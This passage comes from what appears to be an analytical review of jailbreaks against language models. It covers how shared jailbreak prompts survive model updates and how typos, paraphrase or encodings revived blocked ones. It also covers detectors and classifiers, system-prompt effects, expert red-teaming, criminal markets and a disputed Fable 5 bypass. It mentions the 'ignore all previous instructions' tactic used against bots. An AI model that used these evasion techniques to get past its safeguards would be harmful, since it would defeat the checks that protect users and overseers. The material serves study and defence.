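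Suppose the site lists only two prompts. Prompt A has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while prompt B has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice picks A 75% of the time, and an experienced user picks it 10% of the time. The researchers assumed equal numbers of each, so A's share of simulated use is (75% + 10%)/2 = 42.5%. If they had assumed that 90% of users were novices, it would have been 68.5%. The study's charts of jailbreaks rising and falling in popularity therefore depend on assumptions about users as well as on votes, and none shows observed traffic.

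The votes may be poor evidence about the later months, because Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If it did, much of the simulated change in the second half of the year comes from late votes on old prompts.

### Detectors that keep up with changing prompts

To test detectors, Piet and colleagues combined about 3,000 jailbreaks from the simulated draws with about 900 from their relabelled forum data and 19,650 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of logged chatbot conversations. They then trained a small language model to recognize jailbreaks from the prompt alone.

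A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed more jailbreaks over time, with its miss rate rising from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The researchers also retrained the detector every week on its own labels. When the threshold was set to flag one ordinary prompt in a thousand, this version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a version retrained on human labels. The unchanged detector caught 95.8%.

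Retraining a jailbreak detector on its own labels works if new jailbreaks resemble recent ones, because last week's detector can then label most of this week's jailbreaks correctly. When it started with only one week of human labels, the detector made more labeling mistakes and then trained on them. It caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a slightly looser threshold, while a version retrained on human labels caught 99.8%.

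The researchers conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks change slowly, but the design of the dataset makes this result more likely. Most of its jailbreaks come from the 76 JailbreakChat prompts, each of which appears about 40 times on average with different harmful requests. A detector that has learned one of these prompts can recognize it months later. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it.

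The detector caught only 14% of the successful prompts built with GCG strings and 10% of those from AutoDAN, another automated method, because both kinds of jailbreak were unfamiliar to it. The researchers built a second system that detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the request from the text around it, puts ten other harmful requests into that text, and checks whether the model answers them too. This caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on the main dataset, so its main use would be to find new jailbreaks for people to examine.

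### What people type into chatbots

Conversation logs come closer to measuring jailbreak use than posts do. While preparing the WildChat data, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.27%. They examined only the 1,200 prompts that led another model to give a toxic answer, so the true share could be higher.

When jailbreaks are this rare, even a good detector would raise many false alarms. About 274 of every 100,000 prompts would be jailbreaks, and a detector that caught 99.7% of them would find 273. If it also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary prompts, it would raise about 100 false alarms, more than a quarter of everything it flagged.

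*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on 2.2 million logged conversations. Most came from general users, but two of the six datasets came from public red-teaming events at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference. The researchers compared a sample of about 104,000 conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary and readability.

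Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Length was one of the largest differences, but a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary message only about 60% of the time. The complexity of users' messages also stayed roughly level over time. Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how sophisticated people's jailbreaks become, and that developers are not in an endless arms race with ordinary users.

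The study's definition of a jailbreak makes this conclusion doubtful. It counted a user's message as an attempt if an automated score rated it toxic, and the attempt as a success if the reply was toxic too. An exchange of insults would therefore count as a successful jailbreak, but a polite request for weapon instructions framed as fiction would not, even if the model answered it in full. The finding may largely mean that rude conversations are no more complex than polite ones. In the forum data, where users tagged the prompts themselves, jailbreak prompts were about 1.5 times as long as other shared prompts.

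The DEF CON logs are also a poor record of expert technique. The researchers read a sample and found that most conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Many participants asked general-knowledge questions or tested what the system could do, perhaps to prepare for a later attempt.

### Criminal markets

Criminals who want a model without refusals can write a jailbreak, pay for a service that uses one, or run a model with little or no safety training. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of all three in a large archive of cybercrime forums. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 that matched AI-related keywords, and read more than 3,000 of them closely.

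Until late 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI" on most of the major forums. They usually described these products as jailbroken models, often with extra training on hacking material. Many users asked for free access, but researchers found very little discussion of whether the tools were useful. WormGPT, the best-known product, never appeared in more than about 25 threads at a time. Most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products, and researchers found encouraging evidence that those products' safeguards limit misuse.

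The low demand has several likely causes. Beginners can already get ready-made scripts for many crimes, and Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools helped beginners little by comparison. Newcomers also value the company and status that come with learning from other people on a forum. However, the study covers only what people write on these forums, and a criminal with a profitable method has little reason to describe it there. The study also excludes organized crime and government hackers.

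Some products sold as jailbreaks are probably "uncensored" models, which are open models that answer without refusing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for such models and found 32 relevant listings. About 20 promoted applications, including WormGPT, which was advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, an open model. In the others, users explained how to build such an application on one's own computer instead of paying for one. A person with an uncensored model does not need a jailbreak, so better safety training in commercial models would not directly affect this part of the market.

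### Reasons to publish, sell, disclose or withhold

A user who posts a jailbreak can get votes, recognition and help improving it. In the forum data, commenters often discussed whether the prompt worked. But developers can read the same posts and patch the jailbreaks, so someone who wants lasting access has a reason to keep a prompt within a small group, as the Discord users did.

Selling a prompt as text is difficult because any buyer can copy or post it. A seller can instead charge for a service that adds the jailbreak without showing it to the customer. Lin and colleagues examined 212 such services and found that they relied on only eight underlying systems, according to Hughes and colleagues. A patch to one of those systems could disable many services at once, so sellers have a strong reason to keep their prompts secret.

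Some people use these techniques to expose bots rather than to get harmful content. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes people who reply to suspected bots on social media with a command to drop their instructions. If the account obeys, everyone can see that it is automated. This works best in public, so these users have no reason to hide the technique.

Researchers usually tell developers about a jailbreak before publishing it. Shen and colleagues reported their results to four model developers, but only LMSYS, which made Vicuna, had acknowledged them by the time the paper was submitted. Shen and colleagues also released their collection of prompts so that others could build defences. Gasmi and colleagues had a policy that if a prompt scored 80 or more on their 100-point risk scale, they would report it within 48 hours and then wait 90 days before publishing it. The highest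 score among their 198 prompts was 47, so the policy would not have applied to any of them.

Creo and colleagues argue that publishing sophisticated jailbreaks is dangerous because ordinary users could copy methods they would not have invented. Their logs do not show users doing this. In 2023, ideas often moved from users to researchers. DAN, for example, was circulating months before researchers published their first analyses of it. Publication is probably riskiest for methods that take expertise to discover but little skill to reuse.

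## Repeated tests of old jailbreaks on new versions

Each update to a model can block the jailbreaks that users pass around, leave them working, or revive some that an earlier version had blocked. Researchers can test for this by saving the prompts that worked on one version and running them on the next.

### Prompt survival and route survival

Suppose 100 jailbreak prompts worked on one version of a model. After an update, 30 still work as written and another 20 work after rewording. Prompt survival is 30%, but route survival is 50%, because the same way around safety training still works in half the cases. A developer who reran only the original prompts would conclude that the update had stopped 70% of the jailbreaks.

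The 50% also depends on how hard the testers tried. More rewording might have gotten other old jailbreaks to work again, so a measured route survival rate is usually a lower bound.

Chance can distort these figures in two ways. First, rewording a prompt gives it extra tries, so it may succeed even if the new wording makes no difference. A fair test would give the original prompt as many tries. Second, luck affects which prompts enter the test. If a prompt works half the time and testers keep it because it worked once, it has a 50% chance of failing the next time, even on the same version, so testers should rerun the old prompts on the old version too.

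### The 2023 versions of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues tested shared prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using the same 390 prohibited questions on each. The table gives the average success rates for the 55 prompts from the largest groups and for the 129 from smaller groups, along with the rate for the most effective prompt in each set.

| Version | No jailbreak | Largest groups | Best prompt | Smaller groups | Best prompt |
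|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 widely shared prompts (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the model answered questions asked without a jailbreak prompt as often as before, so adding one of the old prompts now made an answer less likely. The model also refused to add 1 and 1 when the researchers put that question into prompts that had stopped working. Both results suggest that OpenAI had trained the model, or a filter around it, to recognize the prompts rather than the harmful requests inside them.

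The researchers then reworded the 55 prompts automatically by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model paraphrase them, or adding random typos. The most effective prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7% with typos in 10% of its words, to 60.0% with translation, and to 71.4% with the better of two paraphrasing methods.

These figures are for the best prompt. The average over all 55 rose much less, from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8% depending on the method, still below the 41.6% for plain questions. Rewording therefore closed much of the gap between the known prompts and plain questions, but on average it did not restore the advantage the prompts had in March. There could still have been gains on questions that the model normally refused, such as those about fraud, that don't show in the average. Each prompt typically had seven to ten rewordings, so extra tries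 may account for some of the increase.

Typos would defeat a patch that depends on exact wording. Suppose a filter looks for a particular 20-word passage. If each word has a 1% chance of containing a typo, the passage stays intact 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 10% per word, it stays intact only 12% of the time. The best prompt's success rate rose similarly, from 51.7% at a 1% typo rate to 77.8% at 5% and 85.7% at 10%. OpenAI's safeguard may not have worked this way, though, and for the average prompt a 5% typo rate was more effective than 10%, perhaps because too many typos damage the prompt itself.

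Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the same three versions with the same questions. Handwritten prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues got answers to 77.2% of the questions in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. Takemoto's own method has the target model reword each request until it answers. He ran it afresh on each version, and it succeeded on more than 80% of the questions every time.

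This contrast compares old prompts from one set of routes with new prompts from another, although it is often what people mean when they call a method robust to updates. Takemoto did not report how many of the rewordings made for the March version still worked in November. They may well have become less effective too, since rewordings produced by a different model worked less often (65.1% against 81.0% on GPT-3.5). He also acknowledges that repeated rewording can change what a request means, and a model that answers a milder question has not necessarily been jailbroken.

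The two studies give very different figures for handwritten prompts on the November version (10.3% and 51.3%), mainly because Shen and colleagues averaged over prompts, while Takemoto counted a question as answered if any of 24 prompts worked. Their judges probably differed too, since Takemoto recorded answers to only 34.4% of the plain questions even with 25 tries at each, while Shen and colleagues reported 41.6%.

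### Silent updates and regressions

Customers can often request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo", and the developer chooses which dated version that name refers to. The developer can therefore switch customers to a different version without any action on their part.

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks, using the models' general names rather than specific versions. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the general GPT-3.5 name from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Success rates then fell for every method except PAIR, in which a second language model revises a prompt after each refusal. Human-written prompts stopped working almost entirely, as did most methods that disguise the request, such as encoding it. Success rates fell relatively little for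 GPTFuzz, which randomly alters human-written prompts, and TAP, a more elaborate method similar to PAIR.

Methods that revise their prompts might last longer because they find new wording for each version. It is unclear from the description of this test whether Chu and colleagues generated new prompts every two weeks or reused the old ones. The result would show that machine-written prompts last longer than handwritten ones only if the prompts were reused. Otherwise, it would show only that the methods still work. The researchers also used the 160 questions that Chouldechova and colleagues later criticized as often harmless, but this problem affects the trend less than the rates themselves.

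The name GPT-4 referred to the same dated version throughout, and the model's results were stable except for small declines with one handwritten prompt and with Base64. Chu and colleagues attributed the small changes in both models to minor updates by OpenAI. Random variation could also explain them, and running the whole test several times on the same day would have shown how large it was.

An update can also make a model easier to jailbreak. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) ran GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP on dated versions of several OpenAI models, and they later extended the study to newer models. Among the GPT-3.5 versions, the one from November 2023 resisted these attacks best, and the January 2024 version was weaker. Customers who used the undated model name went straight from the June version to the January one, so they never received the most resistant version.

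GPT-4 also regressed. The January 2024 version was the most resistant to all three methods, but the April 2024 version was less resistant to GPTFuzz than any other version, including the one from June 2023. The latest of the three GPT-4o versions was generally the most resistant.

The GPT-3.5 regression may have been a side effect of fixing something else. The November version resisted jailbreaks but was bad at ordinary tasks. In one test, it correctly labelled only 18.9% of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two versions. It often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems caused the decline, although OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. A developer would have good reasons to loosen the behaviour of a version that follows instructions poorly and refuses to add 1 and 1 inside a familiar prompt.

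The same study found no steady improvement across generations of Meta's Llama models, but that result is less reliable. Even base models, which have no safety training, were scored as rejecting almost every plain harmful question, probably because the measure counted irrelevant or incoherent text as a rejection.

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from January 2024, but only on classification tasks. GPT-3.5's results shifted in the week of the February switch. They report that OpenAI announces some updates by email and makes others without notice. Anyone comparing versions should therefore request each by its dated name. Outsiders usually can't do this with a chat product, and the developer may also change the product's filters without changing the model.

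### Tests on recent models

Comparable tests on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Developers may rerun old jailbreaks before each release, but most published studies test a set of models only once.

The 2026 re-evaluation by Huang and colleagues comes closest to a repeated test of old jailbreaks on new versions. They ran 11 published methods on four Llama and eight GPT models with the same judge, and success rates generally fell with each newer release, most clearly within a family. Testing all the models in one study removes many of the differences that make older results hard to compare. But the study reports results for whole methods and does not track individual prompts from one version to the next.

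*REPRO* (2026), which describes a program that evolves jailbreak prompts, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little adaptation. The paper attributes this to weaknesses that the Grok models share, but it does not measure the transfer rate systematically. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 fixed jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. It measured how well the models performed once jailbroken, not whether the jailbreaks kept working on newer models. The 28 jailbreaks would suit a repeated test because a program can apply them to any request without using a language model.

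In FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the newer version resisted the attacks better only on biological requests. An average over all five domains could have hidden this.

*Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) warns that its results are a snapshot because developers keep updating their models. That is true of the closed models it tested, but less so of its main target, gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. A safer successor from OpenAI would not change the copies people already have, so a prompt that works on those copies will keep working until their owners replace or retrain them.

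### What a patch covers

A patch can block an exact string, block a class of wordings or fix the cause of a failure. Suppose the publisher's assistant from the earlier example gives away an ending when a user asks for the plot as a bedtime story. The publisher could block that user's exact sentence or all requests to retell a book as a bedtime story. It could also address the cause by training the assistant to withhold endings whatever form the request takes.

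A broader patch stops more rewordings but can also affect more harmless requests. For example, parents who want a bedtime story would notice the second patch. The November version of GPT-3.5 seems to have had a patch broader than one that blocks a single string but narrower than one that blocks a whole class of wordings. It stopped most of the known prompts, including some from small groups, but random typos were enough to make the best one work again.

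In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how far a patch can generalize from a few examples. They assumed that a developer would discover a successful jailbreak only after the model had answered it, and would then try to block similar ones. The test covered six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation over several turns, and long series of invented examples of compliance.

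For each strategy, the researchers gave a language model one or more successful jailbreaks and had it write 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They called this step proliferation. They then used the imitations and ordinary prompts to build five kinds of defence, including a list of text patterns and a safeguard classifier fine-tuned on the new examples.

The researchers tested each defence on new prompts that used the same strategy and on an unseen variant of it. For ciphers, the examples used a letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes, and the variant used Morse code. After one example per strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the variants, while blocking few additional ordinary prompts. The text patterns reduced success more than 15-fold on the original strategies, but they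 lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did.

This is good evidence that a patch can cover a class of wordings and even carry over from one cipher to another. Generating more imitations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. So a developer can make a patch more general without waiting for users to find more jailbreaks.

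The experiment does not show that the patch would hold against someone trying to get past it. The researchers chose the variants in advance, and each was related to a strategy the defence had already been exposed to. The remaining success rate could also be enough for a persistent attacker. If a strategy worked 50% of the time at first, a 93.6% cut would reduce its success rate to 3.2%. An attacker who tried 50 different variants, each with an independent 3.2% chance, would succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

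Chu and colleagues found a similar limit in Meta's Prompt-Guard, a ready-made filter. It stopped nearly all jailbreaks that were handwritten or began from a handwritten prompt, because these share recognizable patterns. TAP, which needs no handwritten prompt, succeeded 59% of the time. With eight defences combined, the handwritten prompts never worked, but TAP succeeded 19% of the time.

### Patching continuously

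Later work mostly tries to automate the cycle of finding and patching jailbreaks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that flags unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. It needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance against each new attack, though one attack took 38. As it learned new attacks, its performance on earlier material varied by only 0.4%.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) applies the idea to a filter in commercial use. The system monitors live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and for harmful subjects the filter does not cover, and updates the filter when it confirms one. The paper points out that the usual filter benchmarks are fixed, so a filter can keep a high score while missing everything that has appeared since the benchmark was made.

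Other systems generate the new attacks themselves. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter on prompts from an attacking program that keeps changing, and reports that the filter catches an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks. That figure comes from the filter's own developers and does not account for false alarms. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) alternates between training the attacker and the chat model, on the reasoning that an attacker would explore few new strategies once it could beat a fixed model.

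Patching the chat model is riskier than patching a filter because further fine-tuning can damage the model's other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) therefore adds a small set of parameters after each round of red-teaming and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Safety improved steadily with little loss of other abilities, whereas repeatedly retraining all of Llama 3.1's parameters on safety data badly reduced its score on a general knowledge test.

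All of these systems can respond only to attacks they observe or generate. They could make a prompt stop working much sooner without closing the route it uses. Piet and colleagues noted the same cycle in their data on shared prompts, where the successful jailbreaks change as developers train against existing ones.

### Keeping the conditions fixed

A fair comparison between versions must use the same questions, judge and number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of tries was enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks on the same models. An update could likewise seem to make a model more or less resistant to jailbreaks only because the tries were numbered or arranged differently in the two tests.

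The system prompt also matters. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks for seven open models with no system prompt. They then ran them with system prompts that each gave the model a personality based on one of five traits from a standard psychological scheme. None of the system prompts was about safety, and the models refused every harmful request that came without a jailbreak.

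One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 1 of 50 requests with no system prompt and on 29 of 50 with a prompt that gave the model a conscientious personality. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt led to a higher success rate than no system prompt. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random sampling does not explain the differences.

Results for two successive Llama models show how this could mislead someone comparing versions. The table gives the success rates of the same attack method against both.

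| Personality in the system prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% |
| Open | 84% | 82% |
| Conscientious | 76% | 86% |
| Extraverted | 80% | 38% |
| Agreeable | 72% | 52% |
| Neurotic | 72% | 72% |

The newer model looks no safer with no system prompt, much safer with the extraverted personality, and slightly less safe with the conscientious one. A tester who used different system prompts for the old and new versions could find a large improvement or none.

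Ordinary instructions had similar effects. With no system prompt, the attack succeeded 14% of the time on Llama 2 13B. Giving the model the role of a philosophy tutor raised that rate by 50 percentage points, while the role of a performance engineer lowered it by 10. The effect also depended on wording. The original "agreeable" prompt lowered the rate from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it raised the rate to an average of 18.4%.

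These were small open models, most of them several years old, and the effect was weak on models that the attack almost always defeated. The effect may also be weaker in current products. But companies change the system prompts of their chat products, and outsiders cannot always see those prompts. If a tester finds that an old jailbreak has stopped working, the cause may be a new system prompt rather than a new model.

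### Famous prompts

Many repeated tests use well-known prompts because these are easy to obtain and other researchers have used them. But developers are most likely to have patched their models against these prompts, so a model's resistance to them is a poor guide to its resistance to less familiar prompts that use the same routes.

In tests by Shen and colleagues, the famous prompts, those from the largest groups, worked slightly better than the others in March but less well after the November update. Three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while none from the largest groups reached 50%.

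Chu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with the three prompts that had the most votes on JailbreakChat, and the success rate was between 0% and 2%. With no jailbreak, the model answered 39% of the questions. An automated search that adapted a different template succeeded on 88%. Someone who had tested only the three JailbreakChat prompts might have concluded that the model was nearly immune to jailbreaks.

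Some automated defences could reinforce this bias. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that updates its collection of jailbreaks weekly or monthly by searching for public datasets, using their popularity as a sign of quality. The filter also looks for new research papers, which should broaden its coverage, but a prompt that circulates in a private group would not appear in either source until someone published it. FAR.AI rewrote most of its techniques to avoid this bias.

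Measuring both kinds of survival requires two sets of prompts. Old prompts, run exactly as written, show what a person who copies one from a forum would experience. The tester also needs new prompts that use the same routes, and keeps them private until the comparison is over. These show whether the update did more than block familiar text. Neither set would reveal a route that nobody had used before the update, so some expert testers instead measure how long they take to find a new jailbreak.

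## Expert tests and incidents in deployed systems

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, measures the strength of a company's safeguards partly by how long the institute's experts take to get past them. Working with the developer, the experts act as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that they found one in every system they tested. When giving prohibited information, the jailbroken systems were about as accurate as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

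These tests cover the whole product, including its filters, and the experts can change their approach after each refusal. Most of the experiments on open models lack both features. Outsiders can check very little, though, because the testers keep the attacks secret and sometimes also withhold the names of the systems.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the first system. The second took more than seven hours of expert effort, about 40 times as long, and the testers had to develop a new jailbreak.

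UK AISI does not name the systems, which may come from different companies, so the ratio does not measure one developer's progress. The ratio also depends heavily on the ten-minute figure. If the first company had blocked that one public jailbreak, the expert would have had to find another, which could have taken an hour or a day. The seven-hour figure is more informative because it shows that a company can defend a subject well enough that experts must invent a new jailbreak, although seven hours is still only about one working day. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and cautions that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

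The institute credits the improvement to better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster work to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Its comparison does not separate their effects, so it can't show how much the classifiers contributed.

Safeguards had improved much less for other subjects and on some companies' systems, a few of which could still be bypassed with basic public jailbreaks. Some prohibited requests outside the best-defended areas needed no jailbreak. One reason protection varies by subject is that a company may build a classifier for only one, and a filter that recognizes questions about pathogens won't block requests for help with fraud. Biological misuse may also be easier to filter because fewer people have a harmless reason to ask about it.

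More capable models were not reliably safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition on AI agents. It found almost no relationship, with GPQA scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute also notes that an attacker and a model can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument for safety-capability parity.

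### How the classifiers are set

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, relied heavily on safeguard classifiers, which Anthropic described in its launch announcement as an extension of its existing ones. They looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback to the older model.

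Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk, and almost all dangerous requests score above 60. If the classifier blocks only requests that score above 60, an attacker can get through by disguising a request so that its score drops from 65 to 55. Lowering the threshold to 40 stops this attack but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60.

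A margin also affects how much harm a successful attack can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only behaviour inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. On this view, many prompts that get past the filter do little damage. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic having drawn the line between harmless and dangerous behaviour correctly.

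OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 models to refuse and also added classifiers that monitor the activations of Sol, the most capable model in the family, and Terra, the mid-sized one, as they generate an answer, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The classifiers can interrupt an answer before the user sees all of it. This is a commercial use of the idea that different jailbreaks may produce similar internal changes, though the classifiers detect signs of dangerous content and not only a missing refusal.

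A second OpenAI system monitors the text of conversations. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, a fast classifier first picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the response breaks the rules. This saves computing power because the slower model reads only a small share of the traffic, but that model can't catch anything the classifier misses. If the classifier caught 98% of harmful conversations and the reasoning model caught 95% of those, together they would catch about 93%.

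Safeguards that work side by side can stop more jailbreaks than either one alone. If a jailbreak gets past a model's trained refusal 10% of the time and a separate output filter 5% of the time, it gets past both in 0.5% of attempts, provided the two failures are independent. That independence is doubtful, because an encoding that neither the safety training nor the filter covers could defeat both at once, in which case the second layer would add almost no protection.

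Both companies also watch for misuse across many requests. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep 30 days of Fable 5 traffic, partly to investigate new jailbreaks. Monitoring matters most against attackers who rely on repeated tries. A prompt that works 2% of the time will eventually succeed if the attacker has unlimited tries. If each failed try carries a 5% chance that the developer suspends the account, the chance of a success before suspension falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%. An attacker can open more accounts, so monitoring makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

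### The tests before Fable 5's release

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only selected organizations, mostly working on cyber defence, could use Mythos 5. In the worst case, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give the public the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those organizations.

Before the release, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. If such discoveries came at random at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average search time below about 330 hours. Real searches are less regular, because some testers are much better than others and a group that learns from its failures speeds up over time. UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief testing window, which suggests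 that the most skilled testers might need much less time than the average.

Another external partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that the model resists attackers who copy prompts from the internet, but weaker evidence that it resists new jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote at launch that it would probably never be able to rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

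Almost at once, a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed the safeguards by using several agents together, and posted examples about cybersecurity and chemistry, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic denied that the examples showed a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. To settle this kind of disagreement, other people would need to run the technique on fresh harmful requests, count the failures as well as the successes, and check whether a weaker model gives the same answers without a jailbreak. They can't do any of this if the person who found the technique keeps it private and posts only the outputs.

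### Eighteen days under export controls

A different report led to government action. Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to S&P Global (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with the White House.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The letter, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), covered every destination and foreign nationals inside the United States. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice under export law that a particular company needs a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce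 Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* traces the authority to a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

The order did not formally ban use by Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June, the government relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The order lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Some headlines give a rounded-down figure of two weeks, such as Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back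 online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Anthropic's commitments in return included looking proactively for security risks and cooperating with the government, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarized. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

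### What the two sides dispute

The sequence of events is well documented, but the government and Anthropic disagree about what the Amazon technique could do and how Anthropic responded. Much of the government's version comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the press, and many of Anthropic's technical claims are based on its own tests.

| Question | US officials | Anthropic and its supporters |
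|---|---|---|
| What did the technique unlock? | The full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | A few minor vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find |
| How many groups found it? | Amazon and five other companies | Anthropic understood that one potential jailbreak had reached the government |
| How did Anthropic react? | It brushed off the first warnings | Executives were in touch within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |
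| What did the government provide? | A chance to engage before the order | No details at first, and a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes |
| What was the reason for the order? | A government evaluation of the risks | Verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |

Most of the officials' account, along with the 15-minute and 90-minute claims, comes from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

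Some people doubt that this counts as a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the Amazon findings, called the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting" and said that defenders need such abilities. Whether it was a jailbreak depends partly on how the word is defined. The prompts got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were supposed to block, so it was a bypass in the ordinary sense, though that doesn't show it was dangerous.

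Anthropic's best evidence that the reported examples were not dangerous is a comparison with other models. The company reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If so, the examples gave an attacker nothing new.

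This only partly answers the government's concern, because the examples don't show the most the model would have done with the same technique on harder tasks. A better test would apply the technique to problems that otherwise only Mythos 5 can solve and see whether Fable 5 solves them too. If it did, the officials' claim about full cyber abilities would be right even though the first examples were trivial.

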